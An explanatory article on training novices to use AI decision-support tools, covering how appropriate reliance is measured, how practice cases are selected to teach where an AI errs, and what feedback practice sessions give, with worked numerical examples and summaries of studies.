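# Training novices to use AI decision support through low-stakes practice with feedback

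## What does a person need to learn before using an AI decision tool?

AI decision support is software that gives a person a prediction, score or recommendation about a case but leaves the decision to them. Doctors use it to screen for breast cancer, lenders to assess loan applications, and some child welfare agencies to estimate the risk to a child. The quality of these decisions depends partly on the software's accuracy and partly on whether the person can tell when to follow it. Onboarding is the teaching a person receives about a particular tool before using it on real cases. It ranges from a slide deck to a series of simulated cases in which the learner decides, sees the AI's output and then gets feedback.

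For example, a pathologist grading prostate cancer examines tissue from a needle biopsy and assigns it a grade group, a number for the severity of the cancer. *Onboarding Materials as Cross-functional Boundary Objects for Developing AI Assistants* (Cai, Winter and colleagues, 2021) describes an AI assistant that a team at Google built for this work. The assistant runs inside the pathologist's slide viewer and lays its predictions over the tissue. The pathologist can hide the predictions and still decides the grade.

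A person may need to learn the task itself, how the tool makes mistakes, and how accurate their own judgment is. A trainee who cannot tell grade group 1 from grade group 2 has little basis for judging the AI's answer. Users also need to know about errors that a human expert wouldn't make. The prostate model learned to match visual patterns to labels and had no training in biology, so it would occasionally split a single gland and mark one half as cancerous, which no pathologist would do. Experienced users may not know their own weaknesses either. Comparison with the model showed that general pathologists were prone to grading group 1 cancers as group 2, but they did not know how their weaknesses compared with the AI's. The word "novice" therefore needs a qualifier, because a pathologist with twenty years of experience is new to the tool but not the task, while a medical student is new to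 both.

People need to learn how good they are at the task themselves, because this affects how they treat the AI's advice. In *Knowing About Knowing*, He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023) gave 249 people logic questions with AI advice. Participants who performed poorly but overrated themselves relied on the AI less than the others did. The researchers also tried a tutorial that showed participants the correct answer after a mistake and explained why their choice was wrong. Self-ratings became more accurate, but the effect on reliance was mixed. People who had overrated themselves made better use of the advice, people who had underrated themselves made significantly worse use of it, and the overall gain was not statistically significant. The researchers suspect that people who discovered they were better than they had thought also began to see themselves as better than the AI.

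### Too much reliance and too little

Over-reliance is following the AI when it is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting it when it is right. Appropriate reliance means avoiding both. These terms describe behaviour, which can have several causes. Automation bias, a tendency to defer to automated advice without properly weighing it, leads to over-reliance. Algorithm aversion leads to under-reliance. He and colleagues note that people who see an algorithm and a human forecaster make the same mistake lose confidence in the algorithm faster, and that some then refuse a tool that would outperform them. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, add complacency and people's belief in their own ability to decide without help to these causes.

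Agreement with the AI is a poor measure of any of this. If a doctor and an AI both call a sample benign, nobody can tell whether the doctor relied on the AI or would have reached the same answer alone. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore ask people to decide first, then show them the advice and ask for a final decision. They exclude cases in which the first decision matches the advice. This leaves four outcomes, which von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025), in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, describe as follows.

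| First judgment | AI advice | What the person does | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Adopts the advice | Correct AI reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Keeps own judgment | Incorrect self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Keeps own judgment | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Adopts the advice | Over-reliance |

Two ratios summarise the table. Relative AI reliance is the share of correct advice that people adopt when their first judgment was wrong:

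relative AI reliance = correct AI reliance ÷ (correct AI reliance + incorrect self-reliance)

Relative self-reliance is the share of correct first judgments that people keep when the AI was wrong:

relative self-reliance = correct self-reliance ÷ (correct self-reliance + over-reliance)

An ideal user would score 1 on both. "Over-reliance" in the table is narrower than in everyday use, since it counts only people who gave up a correct answer because of the AI's advice. It excludes people who started with a wrong answer that the AI then confirmed.

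### One hundred cases

Suppose a person and an AI work through 100 yes-or-no decisions. Both are right in 60, only the AI in 20, only the person in 10, and neither in 10. Alone, the person would get 70 right and the AI 80.

Now the person sees the AI's advice and keeps the shared answer wherever the two agree. The person adopts the advice in 14 of the 20 cases in which only the AI is right, so relative AI reliance is 14 ÷ 20, or 0.7. The person keeps their own answer in 6 of the 10 cases in which only they are right, so relative self-reliance is 6 ÷ 10, or 0.6. The pair scores 60 + 14 + 6 = 80, which is ten points better than the person alone and no better than the AI alone. With perfect reliance, the pair would have scored 60 + 20 + 10 = 90.

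A cruder count would have given different results. The AI was right 80 times, and the person ended up with its answer in 74 of those cases (92.5%). The AI was wrong 20 times, and the person ended up with a different answer in only 6 (30%). The first figure makes the person look better at using the AI's advice than they were, because it includes 60 cases that needed no persuading. The second counts 10 cases as poor reliance even though the person and the AI had gone wrong independently.

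So training could add up to ten points, but much depends on the kind of training. Suppose a session only raises the person's trust in the tool, so that they adopt 17 of the 20 good recommendations but keep only 3 of the 10 good judgments. The score is 60 + 17 + 3 = 80, the same as before training, because the person makes different errors but just as many. If the session instead taught them where the AI tends to fail, they might adopt 16 of the good recommendations and keep 8 of the good judgments, for a score of 84.

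Experiments with explanations, the notes that show how the AI reached its advice, have produced results similar to those of the first session. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations using examples raised relative AI reliance by 0.3% to 32.9% compared with explanations that listed influential features. They also lowered relative self-reliance by 1.0% to 24.6% compared with no explanation. These wide ranges leave the size of either effect uncertain, but reporting only one of the ratios would have been misleading. Results were better in a later experiment, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), where explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, with no measurable loss in people's ability to correct bad advice. Participants corrected wrong advice in only 40.0% of trials without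 explanations and 37.7% with them.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) separates following the AI too often or too seldom from following it in the wrong cases. The person in the example followed the AI in 18 of the 30 disagreements, accepting 14 good recommendations and 4 bad ones. The ideal number was 20, so the person followed the AI slightly too seldom. Someone who also followed it 18 times, but chose the cases perfectly, would have scored 60 + 18 + 10 = 88 out of a possible 90. Of the ten points the person lost, two therefore came from following the AI too seldom and eight from failing to tell good recommendations from bad ones. Telling people to trust the tool more, or to trust it less, addresses only the first two points.

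The figure of 90 assumes that something in the case file or on the screen lets the person tell which disagreements with the AI they are right about. Guo and colleagues set their benchmark at the best score a perfectly rational person could expect from the information available, which may be well below 90. Their lower reference point is the score of the person or the AI working alone, whichever is higher, which is 80 in this case. Schemmer and colleagues similarly distinguish random errors, which follow no pattern, from systematic ones. Onboarding is worthwhile only where the AI's errors have a pattern, because no training could teach anyone to spot random errors. If all the errors were random, the sensible policy would be to follow either the person or the AI, whichever is more accurate on average.

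Von Felten and colleagues built two versions of a tool that helped 46 participants tell colds, influenza and dengue fever apart. They trained one version on balanced data and the other on data with too many dengue cases, as might happen if a developer collected records during an outbreak. Participants were worse at judging when to rely on the dengue-heavy version. A teacher could point out in a sentence that a tool tends to over-diagnose one disease.

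Skill at the task also affects the pair's score, because it changes which cases the person gets right unaided. Suppose the person learns to solve five more cases, and so would score 75 alone, while both ratios stay the same. If the AI already gets those cases right, the pair's score rises from 80 to 81.5. If the AI gets them wrong, the pair's score rises to 83 and the ceiling rises from 90 to 95. The same amount of learning therefore adds twice as much to the pair's score when it covers cases the AI gets wrong.

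### What practitioners want to know

For *Hello AI* (2019), Cai, Winter and colleagues interviewed 21 pathologists before, during and after showing them an AI's predictions for prostate cancer. The pathologists wanted to know at the outset about the model's known strengths and limitations, its point of view and what its makers had optimised it for. Much research on explanations had concentrated more narrowly on why a model gave a particular answer. The pathologists compared the information they wanted to what they learn over time about colleagues they ask for a second opinion. For example, a pathologist who knows that a colleague grades severely can allow for it.

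In their 2021 account of building the training materials, Cai and colleagues sort these wishes under four headings. Capabilities and limitations include performance on cases humans find hard, such as damaged tissue. Functionality covers what information the assistant uses, for instance whether it has the patient's history. The medical point of view covers whose labels the developers treated as correct, and whether the assistant tends to give severe or lenient grades. The design objective covers choices such as whether to accept more false alarms in order to miss fewer tumours.

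The team found it harder to answer the questions than to list them. They first offered standard performance figures, but pathologists did not know how to use them. The pathologists wanted to know how likely they were to be over-grading if they thought a case was group 2. The team eventually turned its data into advice: a pathologist who is torn between groups 1 and 2, and sees the assistant choose 1, should consider that suggestion carefully. This advice draws on all three kinds of knowledge, because it assumes that the pathologist can recognise a borderline case and combines a strength of the tool with a weakness of its users.

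Twenty pathologists then received the material as a slide deck, with a short summary in each of the study's eight weeks. Seventeen of them completed a survey at the end. Many called the advice on groups 1 and 2 the most useful part, but only nine of the 17 mentioned it when asked what they remembered. Those nine graded 78% of cases correctly with the AI's help, against 72% for the other eight. Without the AI, the two sets scored 71% and 69%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. These results don't establish that the advice helped, because the team made the comparison after the fact and without random assignment. More attentive pathologists may have both remembered the advice and used the AI better.

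Several social service practitioners in one study feared that less experienced workers would fail to recognise a weak suggestion from an AI tool and act on it. *Empowering Social Service with AI* (Tan, Soh and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops with 27 practitioners in a Southeast Asian country in late 2023, followed by a trial in May 2024 in which 24 more tried a prototype built on the language model GPT-4 Turbo, using anonymised files from their own cases. The tool drafted reports, assessed risks and suggested plans for helping a client. One supervisor spoke of "spoonfeeding" junior staff, and a centre director wondered whether the tool would weaken workers' ability to make assessments.

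The sessions partly supported this fear. One worker found that the tool had left the risk of violence out of its assessment of a family conflict. Another rejected a recommended family workshop because the client was reluctant to accept outside help, and a third judged that a client lacked the intellectual capacity for the recommended therapy. These corrections required knowledge that the workers had and the AI lacked. Researchers use the term "critical use" for weighing one's own knowledge against the AI's. A worker with no formal training in cognitive behavioural therapy welcomed the tool's plan for it as a starting point. That is a real benefit, but someone who needs the plan because they lack training will find it hard to notice its mistakes.

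A senior social worker did not share some colleagues' alarm, arguing that anyone who followed the tool blindly would soon be found out in front of the client, because the work happens face to face. Tan and colleagues collected opinions and did not measure how often junior staff accept bad output, so their study cannot settle the disagreement. Language models have improved a great deal since May 2024. Fewer bad suggestions would mean less harm, but would also give newcomers fewer chances to learn to recognize bad ones.

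### Briefing, tutorial and practice

One reader of the pathologists' slide deck, a briefing on the AI assistant, complained that the material was hard to absorb without seeing the assistant in use. In *Improving Health Professionals' Onboarding with AI and XAI*, Lee, Choo and Thilarajah (2024) introduced 12 health professionals and four students to an AI system for assessing stroke rehabilitation and heard similar feedback. Besides performance figures, the participants wanted benchmarks to compare those figures with, an explanation of the practical benefits, and a chance to try the system.

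A tutorial leads the learner through selected examples and points out what to notice in each. In practice with feedback, the learner sees the AI's output on a case, commits to a decision, and then finds out something about how good the decision was. Researchers use these labels loosely. For example, the training that He and colleagues call a tutorial had people answer questions and then corrected them, which makes it practice with feedback by this definition. The distinction matters because a tutorial can teach learners that an AI fails on damaged tissue, but they have to make decisions before anyone can tell whether they will act on that knowledge or how accurate they are.

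Accelerated practice gives a worker, within hours, the variety of cases they would otherwise meet over months, with immediate feedback. Low-stakes practice uses simulated or long-closed cases, so mistakes harm nobody. The senior social worker was probably right that blind trust in a tool is exposed sooner or later, and low-stakes practice can expose it before the worker sees real clients.

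## How are practice cases chosen to teach where an AI is right and wrong?

The simplest practice session draws cases at random from those the tool will be used on. Learners then see a representative sample of the AI's work, but most of the cases teach them little about when to rely on the AI. In 70 of the 100 cases in the earlier example, it made no difference whether the person chose their own answer or the AI's. Ten random cases would include, on average, two in which only the AI is right and one in which only the person is.

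One case is rarely enough to reveal a pattern. Suppose the AI fails on a type of case that makes up 5% of the total. Ten random cases have about a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of including at least one of these, and a less than 9% chance of including two or more. A learner would need 45 random cases for a 90% chance of seeing even one. A teacher who knew about the problem could show two examples in the first five minutes.

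Hand-picked cases should therefore teach faster, but that depends on what the teacher picks them for. In *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?*, Lai, Liu and Tan (2020) picked cases to represent what a model had learned about telling genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. The data, taken from earlier research, were 800 TripAdvisor reviews of Chicago hotels and 800 reviews crowdworkers wrote about imagined stays. A simple model classified 86% of new reviews correctly. It had learned, for example, that the word "Chicago" suggests a fake, because people who invent a stay tend to name the city instead of specific places.

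In most of the tutorials, learners judged ten reviews one at a time. After each, they saw the true answer, the model's answer and the ten words that had counted most in the model's answer. One tutorial used random reviews. A second used reviews chosen to include as many of the model's important words as possible, and a third favoured important words that came up again at least three reviews later. The researchers also tested written guidelines from scientific papers, alone and with the third tutorial's reviews.

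The study assigned 480 crowdworkers to one of the five tutorials or to no training, and each then judged 20 new reviews without help. Accuracy was around 60% after every tutorial. Only the guidelines and the random examples led to statistically significantly higher accuracy than no training. No tutorial was significantly better than another, so the study found no advantage in selected examples over random ones. Nine in ten people who had both the guidelines and the spaced examples called the training useful, although they scored no higher than the rest.

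The explanations may have been part of the problem. In a smaller study with 16 graduate students, all 12 who saw selected examples were confused about why the model treated certain words as suspicious, and seven of them simply memorised words. The model also happened to classify all ten tutorial reviews correctly, so nobody saw it make a mistake. Lai and colleagues wanted people to learn the model's patterns and use them to spot fakes, which is a different skill from knowing when to trust the model. In a second experiment, people who could see the model's colour-coded words during the test reached about 70%, which was lower than they would have scored by accepting the model's answer every time.

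### A model of the learner

In *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021) choose cases for their effect on a learner's reliance on the AI. They begin with a mathematical model of the learner, which they use to predict how the learner will behave after seeing a given set of examples.

The learner sees a case z and a message a from the AI, and a rule r(z, a) determines what they do:

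- if r(z, a) = 1, the learner uses the AI's answer
- if r(z, a) = 0, the learner uses their own

The learner's rule for when to use the AI represents their mental model of it, meaning their beliefs about where it does well and where it fails. Before teaching, the learner follows a prior rule, such as using the AI whenever they think their own chance of error is above some threshold.

Each teaching example replaces the prior rule for cases that resemble it. Example zᵢ carries a lesson rᵢ, which is either 1 (use the AI) or 0 (don't), and it has a region around it. The region contains every case whose similarity to the example, K(z, zᵢ), is above a threshold γᵢ. A high threshold gives a small region and a low one gives a large region. When a new case arrives, the learner does one of the following:

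- if the case is in no region, they follow the prior rule
- if it is in one region, they follow that region's lesson
- if it is in several, the lessons vote, and each vote has a weight equal to the similarity between the case and the example

The idea comes from psychological research suggesting that people make difficult decisions by recalling similar cases. The researchers could measure similarity by asking the learner to compare cases, but they mostly use an embedding, a list of numbers that a neural network assigns to a text or image so that similar items get similar numbers.

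The correct lesson for a practice case depends on both the learner and the AI. The learner should be taught to use the AI if their expected error on the case is at least as large as the AI's, and not to use it otherwise. Two doctors using the same tool should therefore get different lessons if one is excellent at reading a certain kind of scan and the other is poor at it.

### Choosing between three lessons

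The selection algorithm starts with no examples and adds them one at a time. At each step, it tries every candidate example with every possible region size, calculates how many mistakes the model learner would then make across all the practice cases, and keeps the example that leaves the fewest. This is a greedy algorithm, meaning that it takes the largest immediate gain at each step and never revises earlier choices.

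Suppose a learner is about to use a tool that detects traffic lights in photographs, and at first accepts all of its answers. In 100 practice photographs, this causes 12 mistakes that the learner would have avoided alone. There is time for two of three possible lessons, which teach the learner to ignore the AI in photographs with rain, with neon, or taken at night. No photograph has both rain and neon, but three of the rain mistakes and three of the neon mistakes also happened at night.

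| Lesson | Mistakes it fixes on its own | Mistakes it fixes after the night lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the AI at night | 6 | – |
| Ignore the AI in heavy rain | 5 | 2 |
| Ignore the AI near neon signs | 5 | 2 |

The algorithm first picks the night lesson, which cuts the mistakes from 12 to 6. Adding either of the other lessons cuts them to 4. The best pair is rain and neon, which together fix 10 mistakes and leave 2. The greedy choice is good but not the best, because the night lesson overlaps with both of the others.

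A lesson can also cover too large a region. Suppose the night lesson were extended to dusk, where it would fix one more mistake but also cover three photographs that the AI gets right and the learner gets wrong. The wider lesson would fix seven mistakes and cause three, for a net gain of four instead of six. A setting called α limits such exceptions by specifying the minimum share of cases in a region that must have the same best action. With α = 1, a lesson has no exceptions among the practice cases.

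Mozannar and colleagues prove that, with α = 1, the greedy choice can't be too far from the best one. If L is the number of mistakes that remain, then

L(chosen examples) ≤ (1 − 1/e) × L(best examples) + (1/e) × L(no examples)

where e is about 2.718, so 1 − 1/e is about 0.63. In other words, the chosen examples remove at least 63% of the mistakes that the best possible set of the same size would remove. The best pair in the example removes ten, so the algorithm had to remove at least seven, and it actually removed eight.

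The proof relies on two properties. Adding a lesson never creates mistakes when every region is consistent, and a lesson's benefit can only shrink as other lessons cover some of the same cases. Each of the m steps in choosing m examples therefore closes at least 1/m of the remaining gap to the best set. After m steps, at most (1 − 1/m)ᵐ of the original gap is left, which is always less than 1/e. The researchers also show that a more general version of the problem is NP-hard, so nobody knows an efficient way to find the best set in every large instance.

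"Near-optimal" therefore describes how one set of examples compares with others for the model learner. It doesn't mean that a real person will improve. The guarantee assumes that learners generalise by similarity, learn from each example exactly the region the teacher intended, and face the same cases the algorithm used for its calculations. It also assumes that their skill at the task stays fixed during training, which is more realistic for an experienced pathologist than for a medical student.

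Simulations show how much the choice of practice cases depends on knowing the learner. In one set, Mozannar and colleagues created learners who were more accurate than the AI but relied on it too often, then measured how far each learner remained from the best possible accuracy after 30 examples.

| Conditions | Remaining gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The algorithm knows the learner's error rates and prior rule | 6.4 |
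| The algorithm doesn't know the prior rule | 6.9 |
| The learner misjudges the size of the regions | 9.7 |
| The algorithm doesn't know the learner's error rates | 13.5 |
| The algorithm knows neither, and the learner misjudges the regions | 15.1 |
| No teaching | 16.7 |

Results varied a lot between runs, but teaching without any information about the learner achieved very little. Rough information was enough, since results were not noticeably worse when the algorithm's estimates of the learner's error rate on each topic were off by up to 25 percentage points.

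Chosen examples also raised accuracy modestly faster than random ones. In an image-recognition simulation, the learner was perfect on six categories and guessed on the other four. Four chosen examples raised accuracy from 91.0% to 96.3%, while eight random examples raised it to 95.3%. The best possible score was 97.9%.

### Half the learners found the pattern

The researchers then tested the method on crowdworkers, who answered questions about short passages from Wikipedia. They had hoped to use a real question-answering model, but its errors formed only a few small regions. So they simulated an AI that was always right on some of 11 topics, such as soccer or politics, and always wrong on the others. This made the correct lessons unusually clear. It also made the learner's own skill less important, because ignoring an AI that is always wrong can't make anyone less accurate.

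Training consisted of nine examples. For each, the learner:

1. answered the question or pressed a button to let the AI answer
2. saw the correct answer and the AI's answer
3. saw two contrasting examples from the edge of the region, along with the words most typical of it
4. wrote down a rule about when to use the AI

The contrasting examples lay on either side of the boundary and called for opposite actions, which was meant to show where the lesson stopped applying. Learners then answered 15 test questions without feedback, with their own rules on the screen. They had to decide whether to use the AI's answer without seeing it.

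Three groups of 50 people took part. One had this training, and another had examples chosen by a method similar to one that Lai and colleagues had tested. The third had no training but could see the AI's answers during the test. Scores from 0 to 100 measured how closely the words of each answer matched the correct one. The group with this training averaged 58.2, the untrained group 57.6 and the group with the other training 52.9. The group with this training did about as well as the untrained group, but the untrained group had more information, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training.

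Training seemed to help people recognise when to answer for themselves. On the questions they answered themselves, the trained group scored 67.6 and the untrained group 57.6. But when they used the AI, the trained group did worse, scoring 50.7 against 57.8. Mozannar and colleagues suggest that untrained people often used the AI's answer when they could see it matched their own, because pressing the button was quicker than selecting the answer by hand.

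Only 25 of the 50 trained people wrote accurate rules, such as "the AI is bad at questions about movies". The others wrote rules that were irrelevant or at the wrong level of detail, for example that the AI was good at questions about people when it was good at questions about musicians. With the other training, 14 of 50 wrote accurate rules. People who wrote accurate rules scored 62.8 overall and those who didn't scored 53.5, but careful readers may have been better at both writing rules and answering questions.

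People who wrote accurate rules didn't always follow them. They scored only 53.4 when they used the AI. If they had followed their rules, they would have used it mainly on topics where it was never wrong.

### Rules in plain language

Half the learners had failed to work out the rules for themselves, so the next version of the method gave them the rules. *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023) presents an algorithm, IntegrAI, that finds regions of the data where people rely on the AI too much or too little and describes each region in words.

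The algorithm starts with data on how people behave before training. Some people do the task alone, which shows where they make mistakes, and some do it with the AI, which shows when they choose its answer. For each case, the algorithm compares what people did with what would have worked best. A region is worth teaching if changing people's behaviour there would prevent enough mistakes, so the algorithm would skip a region where the AI does badly but everyone already ignores its answers.

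As in the earlier method, a region is a neighbourhood in an embedding. A case with coordinates x belongs to a region if

‖w ∘ (x − c)‖ < γ

where c is the centre of the region, γ is its radius and w is a list of weights that makes some coordinates count more than others. The coordinates include the AI's output as well as the content of the case. The 2021 algorithm had to place the centre on an actual example and use a fixed measure of similarity. IntegrAI adjusts the centre, radius and weights together, one region at a time, to increase the number of mistakes prevented. It also favours regions that are neither tiny nor huge and in which most cases call for the same action.

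The algorithm then turns this list of numbers into a sentence. It gives a language model captions of 15 cases from inside the region and five from outside, and prompts it for a description that separates the two sets. It then finds the cases that the description gets most wrong, which are the outside case that matches it best and the inside case that matches it least. It adds these to their sets and prompts the model for a new description.

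In one example, the region contained photographs of empty highways at night. The first description mentioned the highway, the night and the weather, but not the lack of cars. The algorithm then found a busy city street at night outside the region. After two rounds of corrections, the description specified a clear, uncongested highway. In a simpler test on pictures that all contained apples, the method produced the description "fruit" without examples from outside the set and "apple" with them.

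The algorithm was less successful at finding the right regions. When the researchers planted known regions in three datasets, the algorithm's matches scored 0.02, 0.17 and 0.07, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. The regions could still be useful. On traffic-light images, a simulated person who followed the rules exactly made errors in 17.8% of cases with the new algorithm's regions, compared with 18.9% with the 2021 algorithm's. The new algorithm had no advantage on a task that required judging the sentiment of sentences.

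Training began with a card that listed the AI's inputs, training data and accuracy for different kinds of case. For traffic lights, the card showed that the AI was right on 90% of images with more than five lights but only 62% of those with one to four. Learners then worked through one exercise per region. In each one, they judged a case with the AI's answer in view and found out whether they and the AI were right. They then saw the region's description, the advice to use or ignore the AI, the accuracy of people and the AI in that region, and a gallery of similar cases. At the end, they repeated the exercises they had got wrong.

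### Traffic lights and exam questions

The researchers tested the training on two tasks. In one, participants decided whether a blurred photograph of a road contained a traffic light, with help from an image-recognition model. In the other, they answered exam-style multiple-choice questions from MMLU, which covers subjects such as marketing and anatomy, with help from GPT-3.5, a language model released in 2022. Most conditions in the traffic-light study had 50 participants. Everyone who worked with the AI saw the introductory card, so "no training" below means no exercises.

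| Condition | Traffic lights: accuracy | Exam questions: accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| Person alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| Person with AI, no training | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| Person with AI after training | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| Training plus recommendations on screen | 79.9% | 73.7% |
| Recommendations without training | 81.4% | 69.8% |

On traffic lights, training raised accuracy by 5.4 percentage points, which was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The average time per image fell from 7.8 seconds to 5.9, and people used the AI's answer on 25.5% of images, up from 16.5%.

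It's less clear that the written descriptions caused the improvement. Another group practised with feedback on cases from a different algorithm's regions, without any descriptions, and scored 80.4%. The 2.2-point difference between the two groups could easily be due to chance. The descriptions were also very general. Several mentioned city streets and highways in various weather, with cars, signs and pedestrians, and would fit most photographs taken from a car. Learners may have gained more from the feedback and the galleries than from the descriptions.

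On traffic lights, displaying recommendations during the test didn't improve on training alone, even though it should have removed the need to remember the rules. Whenever a case fell into one of the regions, the screen showed whether to use or ignore the AI, along with the region's description. Mozannar and colleagues did not test why this didn't help, but trained people who saw recommendations seem to have followed the advice for a whole region instead of judging each photograph. They used the AI's answer on 66.5% of images and scored 79.9%, almost the same as the AI alone. Advice about a region is wrong for some of its cases unless the same choice is right for all of them. Reading the advice also took time, and these participants needed 7.6 seconds per image.

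This explanation doesn't cover every result, because untrained people who saw recommendations used the AI on only 21.4% of images. Perhaps the training also taught people to trust the recommendations.

On exam questions, recommendations without training may have lowered accuracy, which fell by about five points, though the difference was not significant after correction. People also took six seconds longer per question, and their use of the AI fell from 40.0% to 34.2%. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) lists extra clicks and disclaimers as ways to slow people down and reduce their reliance on AI. Reducing reliance helps when people rely on AI too much, but here the AI was 20 points more accurate than people working alone, so relying on it less would often have led to more mistakes.

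The training made no difference on exam questions. Mozannar and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 was so much more accurate than people that they had little to add, and that its explanations already showed when an answer was uncertain. Some included a statement that the question didn't contain enough information. Both suggestions are plausible, but the study didn't test them.

### Why language models are harder to map

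Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, returned to the exam-question result and looked for other causes. They began by asking whether language models' errors form patterns that people could learn at all. They judge a group of questions by two measures:

coverage = the model's errors in the group ÷ all of its errors

error ratio = wrong answers in the group ÷ right answers in the group

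A group of questions is useful for a lesson only if it covers many of the model's errors and has a high ratio of wrong answers to right ones. "Complex problems" might cover many errors but also many questions that the model gets right, so the warning would be of little use. A very narrow group might have a high error ratio but cover almost none of the errors. The researchers treated a group as worth teaching if its error ratio was at least 0.5, or one wrong answer for every two right.

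Such groups did exist. In the health questions from MMLU, two subjects met the standard for GPT-3.5 and together accounted for 36.7% of its errors. In a set of 4,900 school maths problems, GPT-3.5 had five such groups, with 37.6% of its errors. GPT-4o, a stronger model from 2024, had only one, with 11.2%, so a lesson on that group would leave learners unprepared for most of its mistakes. Models have improved further since then, and if their remaining errors are also scattered, lessons on such groups will cover only a small part of them.

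The researchers next tested whether algorithms could find and describe the known groups. Another language model rated the descriptions from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect match), and its ratings agreed closely with a person's. IntegrAI's best average was 3.25. The researchers say that descriptions that score 3 often leave out something important and can mislead. A much simpler method was to give GPT-4o all the questions that a model had got wrong and ask what they had in common. This often did better and came close to 4 in several tests. Poor descriptions may therefore explain part of the 2023 result.

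The choice of outcome may also explain some of it. The 2023 study measured how many questions people got right with the AI's help. A person could learn that GPT-3.5 is bad at statistics, correctly decide not to trust it, and still get a statistics question wrong because they don't know statistics. Stringham and colleagues therefore asked people only whether they would use the AI for a question, and checked whether they could predict its failures.

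Twenty people, mostly doctoral students and their friends, answered a set of questions, studied the descriptions from the 2023 experiment, and then answered the same questions again. Eighteen improved, and the average gain was large. But there was no untrained comparison group, and some people may have improved just from seeing the questions twice. The measure is also easier to do well on than the one it replaced. In a workplace, knowing that the AI is probably wrong helps only if the worker can solve the case or pass it to someone who can.

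Results differed sharply between subjects. Accuracy at predicting failures rose from 13% to 87% for questions about global facts, and from 60% to 92% for elementary maths. It fell from 64% to 12% for moral scenarios and from 50% to 8% for machine learning. People seem to have applied descriptions to the wrong questions. Practice could address this by including cases where a rule seems to apply but doesn't, much like the contrasting examples in the 2021 method. Stringham and colleagues didn't compare different ways of teaching the rules, so whether this would work with language models is unknown.

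## What feedback should practice give, and should the AI fail during it?

After each practice case, a teacher can give the learner three kinds of feedback, each of which teaches something different. Outcome feedback is the correct answer. A running score is the share of cases that the learner and the AI have each got right so far. Feedback on self-assessment compares the learner's actual score with the score they thought they had. All three require an answer key.

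Outcome feedback is most useful when it appears next to both the learner's first judgment and the AI's advice. Suppose a trainee correctly judges a tissue sample to be benign, but switches after the AI labels it cancerous. If the screen marks only the final decision, the trainee may conclude that they misread the sample. Showing the first judgment too lets them see that they read it correctly and then followed bad advice. These mistakes need different remedies, so practice software should record the learner's decision before it shows the advice.

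A running score shows how the learner and the AI compare overall, but it is reliable only after many cases. In the earlier example, the person alone got 70 of 100 cases right and the AI got 80. In a session of ten such cases, the person has about an 18% chance of outscoring the AI and a 20% chance of tying. After 40 cases, the person still has about a 15% chance of winning or tying. A very accurate AI will often make no mistakes in a short session and so look perfect.

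Even an exact score only helps people decide how often to follow the AI, but most of the points lost in that example came from following it in the wrong cases. Separate scores for different types of case would help more, but extra figures are harder to absorb. He and colleagues describe an experiment by You and colleagues in which people saw a series of performance figures instead of an average. Their preference for the algorithm's advice weakened, which the researchers attributed to the extra mental effort.

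### What people learn without the answers

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested how much outcome feedback matters when the advice comes from a language model. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics, probability, logic and general facts. They then discussed five of the questions with the model and could change their answers. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for. In the first four conversations, this was the right answer every time, half the time or never. The researchers used the fifth conversation to measure how much participants had come to trust the model.

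When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the model 67% of the time if it had always been right and 21% of the time if it had always been wrong. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, which was not a reliable difference, so people could fail to notice that a model was always wrong.

The difficulty of the questions helps to explain this. In a preliminary test, 90 students answered 47% of them correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Jones and colleagues cite earlier research in which people sometimes recognised a bad human adviser without seeing the correct answers, for instance when the adviser was much less accurate than they were. An experienced pathologist may therefore recognise a poor tool from its advice alone, but a novice has much less knowledge to compare the advice with and so depends more on outcome feedback.

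Feedback taught students how far to trust the model, but when the model had always been right, feedback left them unprotected against its first mistake. In the first experiment, which had 123 students, the model sometimes argued for a false answer in the fifth conversation. Students who had seen it be right four times moved towards its answer by an estimated 45 points overall on the researchers' measure of confidence, and by 46 points when the answer was false. Students who had seen it be right only half the time moved by 30 points overall and 23 points when the answer was false.

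Participants also tended to rely heavily on the model from the start. Its successes did little to increase their reliance, while evidence of mistakes reduced it. If novices generally begin this way, practice with an AI that never fails will barely change their reliance. These models were unusually easy to judge, though, because four wrong answers out of four are hard to miss once participants see the correct answers. It is much harder to learn about a tool that is wrong once in 20 cases.

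### Twenty errors in one session

Suppose a worker handles ten cases a day with an AI that is wrong in 5% of them. They will meet 20 AI errors in 40 working days, on average. They will learn from these only if they find out how each case ended, which may happen months later or never. A practice set of 40 cases in which the AI is wrong in half also contains 20 errors, and at three minutes a case, the learner can finish it in two hours.

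A learner who practices with an AI that is wrong half the time may come to expect far more errors than real work brings. Even if the learner correctly notices where the AI tends to fail, they may distrust it too much in those cases. Suppose 80% of the AI's errors involve a blurred image, compared with 10% of its correct answers. During practice, the AI would be wrong on about 89% of blurred images, but that share would be lower in real work, where it makes fewer errors.

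| | Practice set | Real work |
|---|---|---|
| Total cases | 40 | 400 |
| AI errors | 20 | 20 |
| Blurred images that the AI gets wrong | 16 | 16 |
| Blurred images that the AI gets right | 2 | 38 |
| Chance that the AI is wrong about a blurred image | 89% | 30% |

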